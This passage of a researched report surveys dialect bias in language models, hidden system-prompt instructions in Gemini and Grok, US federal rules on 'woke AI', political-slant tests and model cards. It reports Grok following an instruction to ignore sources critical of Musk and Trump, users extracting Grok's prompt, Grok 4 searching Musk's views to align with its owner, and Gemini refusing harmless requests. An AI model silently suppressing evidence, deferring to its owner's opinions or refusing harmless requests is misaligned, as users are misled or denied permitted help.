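Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the original study on three newer models in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, using 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the 15 writers in African American English and 3 of the 15 in standard English. When it had to choose between software engineer and janitor for each writer, it chose janitor 14 times for African American English and 8 times for standard English. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose janitor twice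 for each. None of the three models often predicted that a writer in either dialect would get into trouble. The test was very small, and the sentence pairs were imperfect. One "standard" sentence contains "ain't" and differs from its partner only by a dropped *g*.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used the same 2,019 tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard English version scored better on average, but most differences were small to moderate. The largest were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which are partly judgements of writing style. When the models rated both versions together, the differences generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3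 showed large differences on 11 of the 12 traits, including laziness and stupidity. Other Llama models did not consistently show this increase. Where the increase occurs, an employer who asks a model to rank applicants would get more biased results than one who has it score each application alone.

Dialect can also change how a model reads and continues a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets and their translations. The models labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of these differences come from imperfect translation, but when the researchers kept only pairs that passed translation checks, the labels from Google's Gemma 3 still differed in about 13%. All six models were also more likely to continue text in standard English, even when the tweet was in the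 dialect.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar prejudice in German. The researchers gave ten models the same Wikipedia passages in a dialect and in standard German. The models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then decided, for example, which was a psychiatrist and which was a farmworker. On the questions about education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotyped choice about 95% of the time. Within each model family, the larger model was more biased in every comparison that showed a significant difference, consistent with the 2024 finding that larger models had more covert prejudice.

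Bui et al. and Kondapally et al. both found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and they present this as contradicting the earlier work by Hofmann et al. But Hofmann et al. named a race, not a dialect. Both results can be true, because developers have trained models for years not to insult racial groups and have paid little attention to the names of dialects.

A strong association isn't always a prejudice, either. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied an urban variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. They asked models to match Straattaal words and their standard equivalents with one of two personal names. On a scale where 1 means that every choice linked Straattaal with the name typical of a migrant background, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1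 scored 0.80 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Dutch participants made the same association, which is partly accurate, since the variety developed among migrants. A test needs to distinguish linking a dialect with its speakers from judging those speakers negatively, and words such as "lazy" and "stupid" are better for this than names or neighbourhoods.

When the *Nature* paper came out, co-author Sharese King said in the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that there was no solution yet. The remedies researchers have tried since then work only partly. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score, which reduced some differences and increased others. Ullasci and colleagues found that a prompt to ignore dialect helped Claude but not Llama, while having a second model criticise each answer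 narrowed the gap for all three models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering also reduces bias, but only in some cases.

### How much the results matter in practice

Few people would ask a chatbot to finish the sentence "a person who says this tends to be". A good assistant might decline to make such a judgement, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did refuse to pick adjectives when Ullasci and colleagues told it to check its reasoning for dialect bias. Hofmann and colleagues reply that they made the prompts artificial on purpose, because they could not have isolated the effect of dialect if the invented trials had included more evidence. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the verdicts give little evidence of how a model would decide a case with witnesses and documents.

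Many of the differences in probability are also small. The average score for occupations was −0.046, meaning the probability was about 4.5% lower after a text in the dialect. A chatbot user would never notice this difference, but it could matter in a screening tool that ranks thousands of applicants, because small disadvantages decide close cases and here they nearly always fall on the same group. Stanford HAI quotes co-author Dan Jurafsky as saying that using such models for decisions about people "would cause direct harm" to speakers of the dialect.

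The best evidence against large effects in practice comes from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which used real complaints by American consumers about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, class and location. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. In the main test of 1,000 complaints, the share awarded money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Changing the relevant facts moved the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing the style.

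Individual decisions were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Most of these differences were arbitrary rather than the result of prejudice. For Jev, the writer's apparent background explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. A chance choice of words can still lose someone money, and a test for group bias would not detect this.

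Priest's results make it less likely that style influences a model much when it has relevant facts to consider. They may not hold for African American English, which the study did not test. The study also had models judge each complaint alone, the setting in which Kondapally and colleagues found the weaker bias. A comparable test on hiring would need real applications, in both dialects, that compete for the same job.

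### What developers could have measured

Developers have had a published test for this prejudice since March 2024, when the team released the first version of its findings as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The tweets and adjectives are public, so any developer could repeat the test on its own models. OpenAI was better placed to test GPT-4 than the researchers, who had to leave it out of several analyses because OpenAI's interface did not give them all the probabilities they needed.

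Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the prejudice comes from stereotypes in web text, including parodies of Black speech, but they did not trace it to particular documents. Even without knowing the source, a developer can publish a model's results for each dialect next to its ordinary bias scores, both for single texts and for side-by-side comparisons. An employer choosing a model to screen applicants would then have a reason to distrust one that showed this prejudice, even if its answers about race were faultless.

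The people the model judges are in a worse position. An applicant who writes in African American English sees only the decision on their own application and cannot know how the model would have judged the same content in standard English.

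## Hidden instructions in Gemini and Grok, and the US federal rule that followed

A developer's decisions can also bias a model, sometimes when they are meant to correct another bias. Two well-documented cases are Google's image generator in 2024 and the chatbot Grok in 2025. In both, someone at the company had chosen how the product should treat a sensitive subject, and users could tell from its behaviour that something was wrong. The US government then set rules on such choices for the AI it buys.

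### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, as Fox Business reports in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* (2024).

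Gemini passed image requests to a separate model, Imagen 2, and a chatbot in that position can reword a request without showing the user the new wording. Some users got Gemini to repeat what looked like an instruction to add different genders and ethnicities whenever a request didn't specify them. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the *Washington Post* that Google might be adding such terms without showing users, so that a request for a portrait of a chef became one for an Indigenous chef. OpenAI had announced in 2022 that it was diversifying the people in its DALL-E 2 images, and users exposed the method by asking for a person holding a sign, which sometimes showed words such as "black" or "female".

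Google's explanation was less specific. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people. He explained that Google's users come from all over the world and that someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create images of any group.

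The aim was reasonable, since an image model that draws every doctor as a white man is biased too. Google knew about the tuning but, by its own account, had not foreseen the results. Raghavan's post doesn't make clear whether "tuned" means that Google gave the model a written instruction or changed it by training. If Google used a written instruction, publishing it would have let any reader notice that it made no exception for history. If Google used training, there would have been no instruction to publish, and only test results on historical requests would have shown the fault.

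Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and that this was unacceptable. In August 2024, six months after pausing Gemini's ability to generate images of people, the company began to restore it.

### Grok and the sources critical of Musk and Trump

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, and it answers users' questions on Musk's social network X. Musk has promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

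On 23 February 2025, an X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of instructions that Grok received when it searched for information. One of them, which VentureBeat quotes, was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users had already noticed Grok's refusals on this subject. The instruction removed one kind of evidence before Grok wrote its answer, and readers could not tell from the answer that anything was missing.

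Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction the same day. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for changing the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also argued that the episode showed the system working: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason" (post reproduced in the Latin Times).

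He had a point, since many companies instruct their chatbots to keep the system prompt secret, and a similar sentence in one of those prompts might have lasted for months. But xAI had not published its prompt either. Users could learn of the change only because one of them extracted the text. His account became reliable only when Babuschkin confirmed it, because a chatbot can invent a plausible prompt when someone asks for one.

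### The "white genocide" posts

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated topics, including baseball. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false, but Musk, who was born there, had often written about the treatment of white farmers. This time the change was visible in Grok's replies, without anyone having to extract a prompt. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cited both this episode and the one in February as signs of how easily Grok's opinions could be altered. It also noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk, for instance on immigration and transgender issues.

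xAI stated the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and had got round the company's review process. It did not name the person or release the text. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published a version in the *New York Times* that Grok had given her, in which the chatbot was to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and work it into unrelated answers. It fits what Grok did, but without xAI's confirmation nobody outside the company can be sure of the wording.

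For the second time in three months, xAI had blamed one employee acting alone. It now promised to make its reviews stricter, have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can see every later edit. Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, but xAI was the first company to do so after a scandal about the prompt itself.

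### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased, and because the instructions were published, people could read it within days. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that the new wording had led users to accuse the chatbot of leaning right. In another new line, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

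Later that day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. A reader of the repository could fairly have concluded that this published line had caused the scandal.

xAI's apology on 12 July gave a different cause. A software update, it explained, had put a set of retired instructions back into the Grok account's prompt for about 16 hours. They encouraged Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When a post was extremist, Grok's answer became extremist too. xAI reported that it had found the harmful lines by experiments with the instructions, and that the language model underneath was not at fault. Musk had earlier described Grok as too compliant and too eager to please.

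If this account is right, the current prompt on GitHub was only part of the text Grok was running on. The sentence that drew the most suspicion was public, but the sentences xAI blamed had come in through a part of the software that readers of the prompt could not inspect. Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Users who asked it for an opinion on a controversial subject noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's first. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible log of its work showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject.

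Willison also got Grok to print its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when asked for an opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

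Grok favoured its owner's views, although no one has shown that it was told to. Even a complete and accurate copy of its prompt would have given readers false reassurance. The search log, which xAI chose to show to users, exposed the behaviour.

### What a published prompt can show

When a prompt's edit history is public, outsiders can see when each change was made and test its effect. They can run the same model with the old and new versions, ask the same questions many times, and attribute the difference in answers to the wording. The *New York Times* did something like this in September 2025 with 41 political questions written by the polling organisation NORC. Between May and 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, moved to the left. Screenshots could not have shown this mixed pattern.

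The same comparison does not reveal a slant that comes from the corpus or from post-training, because both versions share it. xAI publishes the instructions that Grok receives but not the ones its human raters follow. A company that wanted a lasting slant could train it into the model and leave the prompt neutral.

Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Extracting the running prompt, as Willison did, is a rough check that works only when the chatbot repeats its instructions accurately. A company could offer better evidence by letting an independent auditor compare the repository with the live system at random times. The incidents of May and July each lasted less than a day, so an annual audit would probably have missed both.

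### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025, two weeks after the antisemitic posts, but the order's examples concern the opposite slant. It describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and "another" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, though both descriptions match the reports about Gemini. The order attributes this behavior to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before accuracy, a firmer claim about the cause than Google ever made.

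The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may procure only those developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

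That last exception lets vendors comply through disclosure. The order tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal spending, to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgements. Vendors can disclose the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and should not normally have to hand over model weights. This resembles what many transparency researchers have asked for, since developers can still make contested choices as long as they disclose them.

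Had the rule applied in February 2025, xAI could have invoked the exception by arguing that its instruction about Musk and Trump was readily accessible, because any user could get Grok to repeat it. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so an agency could still have objected that ignoring a class of sources is not objective. The rule against encoding judgements also covers only what developers do intentionally. It doesn't cover a slant that a model picks up from its training data without anyone's knowledge, or Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, if xAI's account is true.

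### What vendors must disclose

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request the first and may request the second if their planned use calls for it.

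| Level | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Minimum | The acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; guides for users; a way to report outputs that violate the principles |
| Enhanced | System prompts; the types of output that filters block; actions in training that affect factual accuracy; results and methods of bias tests; training done abroad; changes made to comply with foreign law; any changes by a reseller |

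Agencies therefore do not have to request system prompts, the documents at the centre of the Grok affair. An agency that asked for the minimum in February 2025 would have received a usage policy and perhaps a model card, neither of which would normally contain instructions for treating sources on Musk. The memorandum suggests that agencies may want more documentation for public-facing models. It also says that some purchases will need test scores in several languages, which could expose gaps like the one Waight and colleagues found between answers in Chinese and English.

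The vendor gives these documents to the agency, but the memorandum requires neither of them to publish anything. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about a benefit may therefore never learn which instructions it follows. This is in tension with the order, whose exception depends on what the end user can see, and with the goal in the memorandum's title of increasing public trust.

Agencies must make compliance a condition of new contracts, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. They should change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memorandum expires after two years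 unless OMB extends it.

### From draft to contract clause

Turning the principles into enforceable contract language proved difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, published a first draft clause on 6 March 2026. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) notes that this draft named DEI as an ideological dogma. A second draft on 17 June dropped the reference to DEI but, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), barred contractors from embedding ideology through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) judged this duty stricter than the one in the March draft.

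Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that a language model gives probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, as the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (商傳媒) reports in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

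The companies got much of what they wanted. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final text drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. They must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output. The policy caps their liability for removal costs at 25% of the order's value. In return, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

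The seven-day notice requirement is the part of the rule that comes closest to covering the Grok incidents, but all of them would have ended before a notice was due. The government could have caught such a change while it was happening only by running its own tests often.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulations. Such deviations let an agency apply a policy before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November as the planned date for adding it to GSA's main schedule of contracts. The Pentagon sent its buyers its own guidance on the two principles in October, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

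### The dispute over the rule

One argument for the rule is that citizens cannot choose which chatbot their government uses, so if a model rewrites history or favours one party, people who disagree with it still pay for it and may have to rely on it. Gemini showed that a leading company could release such a model without noticing the problem. The order does not regulate the private market, and vendors can keep their weights secret and choose their own methods. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) is mostly critical but calls the memorandum a good starting point.

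Hickok's objections concern enforcement. Vendors write their own cards and run their own bias tests, and the memorandum neither specifies how detailed the cards and tests must be nor requires an independent evaluation. The companies that dominate the market already had contracts, so the strictest terms did not immediately apply to them. Users' complaints can go to the vendor, which then decides whether there is a problem. xAI published no system card when it released Grok 4. A later model card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about remedies, and Hickok writes that the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

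A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" posts and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, which in March 2026 was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. The versions that agencies use may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders cannot tell because nobody publishes the government's test results.

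Others argue that the rule is itself biased. The order's definition of DEI includes both falsifying facts about race and sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Falsifying facts is an error by anyone's standard, but these concepts are subjects of research and political argument. A cautious vendor might train a model to avoid them, which would be an ideological judgement made to please a customer. Defenders can answer that the order forbids encoding a view, not discussing one, and that users may ask about anything. They can also point out that Vought's memorandum restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI.

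The final GSA clause reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though the shorter text gives officials fewer ways to do so. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded with the "Hallelujah" of the title to the removal of the principles, which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, because the order remains in force.

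The government's treatment of Anthropic gives some support to this worry. According to 商傳媒, Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and for a time ordered agencies to stop using them. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. The dispute was about military use, not biased answers. Together with the continued purchase of Grok, it suggests that the administration's complaints about ideology have not matched the evidence on bias very closely.

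### How developers measure political slant

Enforcing a rule against slant requires a way to measure it, and the companies have built their own. OpenAI published its method in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. All the models showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording biased the answers more than strongly conservative wording did.

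OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. The figure is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, almost 1% of the political answers could be biased.

Anthropic's method, from November 2025, uses pairs of opposed requests, such as one for an essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and one for the same essay about the Republican approach. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing arguments in 28% of its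 answers, compared with 46% for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic released the questions and the grading instructions, so others can repeat the test or dispute it. It also described how it rewards Claude in post-training for traits such as discussing politics without revealing a party preference. Published system prompts don't include this kind of information. A Claude model did the grading for the main results, although Anthropic found that GPT-5 usually agreed with its verdicts.

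Independent tests have produced less favourable results. In 2026 the *Washington Post* tested newer models on about 29 sensitive issues. According to a summary by 商傳媒, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. In a larger 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all of the models as left-leaning, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this.

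These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model may write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one side when asked whether the minimum wage should rise. Anthropic's pairs test the first situation, and the *Post* tested something closer to the second. One-sided answers are also not always biased. Where the evidence strongly favours one position, a balanced answer would break the truth-seeking principle to satisfy neutrality. Counting left and right answers does not distinguish biased answers from those the evidence supports.

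Vought's memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of evidence a vendor could submit. An agency that accepted only this evidence would have good reason to trust Claude with opposed requests, given its 94% result, but would learn little about what Claude tells a citizen who asks a plain question.

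## What model cards and data documentation can reveal

The model cards and data cards that American agencies must now request from vendors originated in two 2018 proposals. At the time, researchers were finding that commercial AI systems failed particular groups of people, and buyers had no document that would have shown them this. In one test, three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women.

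### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for the data that AI models learn from. Its questions for dataset creators cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who distributes and maintains it.

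Several of the questions concern bias. If the data is a sample of a larger set, the creators should say whether it is representative and how they checked. They should list any subpopulations the dataset identifies, such as age groups, with the share of each, and warn of anything in the collection or cleaning that could lead to unfair treatment of a group. They should also say whether they kept the raw data. Calculating how much of each group's writing a filter removed requires the text from before and after filtering, as with the two versions of C4.

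Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to leave a separate section on legal and ethical considerations unanswered, so the researchers moved such questions into the other sections. They also followed lawyers' advice to replace direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. So companies were already cautious about what they wrote down when the documents were voluntary and the datasets fairly small.

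The proposal acknowledges that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that finding a bias often requires knowing who the people in the data are, which creators who scrape websites usually cannot find out. It also acknowledges that the answers may create legal risks for a company or reveal proprietary information. Even so, filling in a datasheet can expose problems. *BookCorpus*, a widely used collection of books, had no datasheet until outsiders examined it. They found copyright problems, duplicates and unmarked biases, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

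### Model cards

A datasheet describes the data that goes into a model, while a model card describes how the finished model performs. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to publish one or two pages with every model, stating its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, its results, and any ethical concerns or other warnings.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly called for developers to break down test results by group, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a program checks 1,000 comments for abuse, and 50 of them mention gay people. If it makes 20 mistakes on those 50 and 38 on the other 950, it is right 94.2% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on comments that mention gay people. A card with only the overall figure would be accurate but would mislead anyone who wanted to use the program on a gay forum.

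Developers should also report results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black employees were men and worked in the factories, so separate figures for sex and race would have shown nothing wrong.

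The paper includes a sample card for Perspective, a program from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. The card gives results for each word and each version, which show that the first version did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and a later version did much better. The card reveals far less about the training data, which is proprietary. It mentions comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by paid crowdworkers, but not how many comments came from each forum.

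In the standard model card form, Mitchell and colleagues accept that information about training data may "not be possible to provide in practice", and in that case they ask for basic figures on the groups in the data. They warn that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it, and recommend outside audits as well.

Results are harder to break down for a chatbot than for a program that gives each comment a single score, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and whether an answer counts as biased depends on who or what judges it. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards", where developers would report the kinds of prompts they used, how much results varied between runs, how often the model refused, and how they scored the answers. Such details can change the result, as the side-by-side ratings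 of dialect showed.

### How developers fill them in

Model cards have become common, but many contain little about bias. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the site as of October 2022. Fewer than half of its 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

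Only a third of the training sections described the data, which comes to about a quarter of all the cards. More of them gave technical settings, which a programmer needs to repeat the training but which don't show whose writing the model learned from. The evaluation sections usually gave results for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that the original proposal was meant to provide. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations, but nine in ten of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model is not intended for production.

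Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, read the cards of 389 frequently downloaded models, which is more reliable than searching for keywords. They found some information about the training data in 58% and a description of possible bias in 18%. One of the best descriptions is on the card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. When the sentence "This film was filmed in" ends with France, the model gives it a 0.89 probability of being positive, compared with 0.08 for Afghanistan. Any reader can understand this result and repeat the test. By contrast, the card for a small version of Meta's OPT language model only warns in general terms that a lack of diversity in the training data affects the model's quality.

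Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as coverage of bias. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% of 100 model cards covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. The French film example and the warning about OPT would get the same mark on a checklist that records only whether the word "bias" appears.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest recent count, used an automatic tool to check 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found named datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained meaningful information. The true figures may be higher, because the tool probably missed some information. It recorded no intended uses for any model, although Liang and colleagues had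 found sections on uses in model cards on the same site. The share of models with limitations matches the 2022 share, but the two studies counted different sets of models, so the match doesn't show that the share has stayed the same.

Dataset documentation varies even more. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The missing documentation is less worrying than an average would suggest, because the datasets people use most are the best documented.

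Writing a basic card doesn't take long. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking 40 minutes on average for each. But someone who did not train a model can only pass on what others have published about its data, and measuring its biases would take much longer. After the cards were added, downloads rose moderately compared with similar models, though this doesn't show whether users read the cards' warnings.

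In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their foundation models. A topic such as bias or privacy got 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them. Developers averaged 0.77 across seven topics, while outside evaluators averaged 2.64. Part of this gap is to be expected, because an outside study of bias exists only if someone has measured bias, whereas a developer's report has to cover everything about a model. But a reader who relies on the developer's report alone will usually find no more than a vague mention. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to 1.09, but that figure covers only 11 models.

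Even concrete results may not hold once a model is in use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found significant gaps between the performance developers claimed and what others measured after deploying the models.

### Open and closed models compared

"Open" can mean that anyone may download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or that the training data is available too. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first open model, notes that developers who release weights often withhold the training data. Weights and training data are both available for Olmo 3 and for Apertus, a model from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative.

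Model documentation differs most clearly in how much it discloses about data sources. For the 100-billion-token stage that follows the main pretraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues publish a table of every source and its number of tokens. It lists, for example, a synthetic collection called General Reasoning Mix, which supplied 1.87 billion tokens, or 1.87% of the total. The table also marks which sources the team reused or adapted from existing data. Pepe and colleagues describe a card for OpenAI's GPT-2 that names a dataset called WebText and gives its size as 40 gigabytes. OpenAI did not release WebText, so readers cannot inspect its pages. To study the training data of later GPT models and Claude, Waight and colleagues had to rely on phrases the models had memorised.

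The Olmo 3 paper reports that the team kept only English PDFs, and readers can count how much of each language is in the rest of the corpus. Apertus aims to cover many languages, and *Apertus* (2025) reports that its developers released their data preparation recipes, along with the weights and tests. Someone who wanted to know how much state-controlled media Apertus had learned from could follow the recipes and search the resulting data, as long as the original sources were still available.

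When a filter's code is published, researchers can also test it by running it on text by a chosen group and counting how much it keeps. *AboutMe* found that this may be impossible with a closed model.

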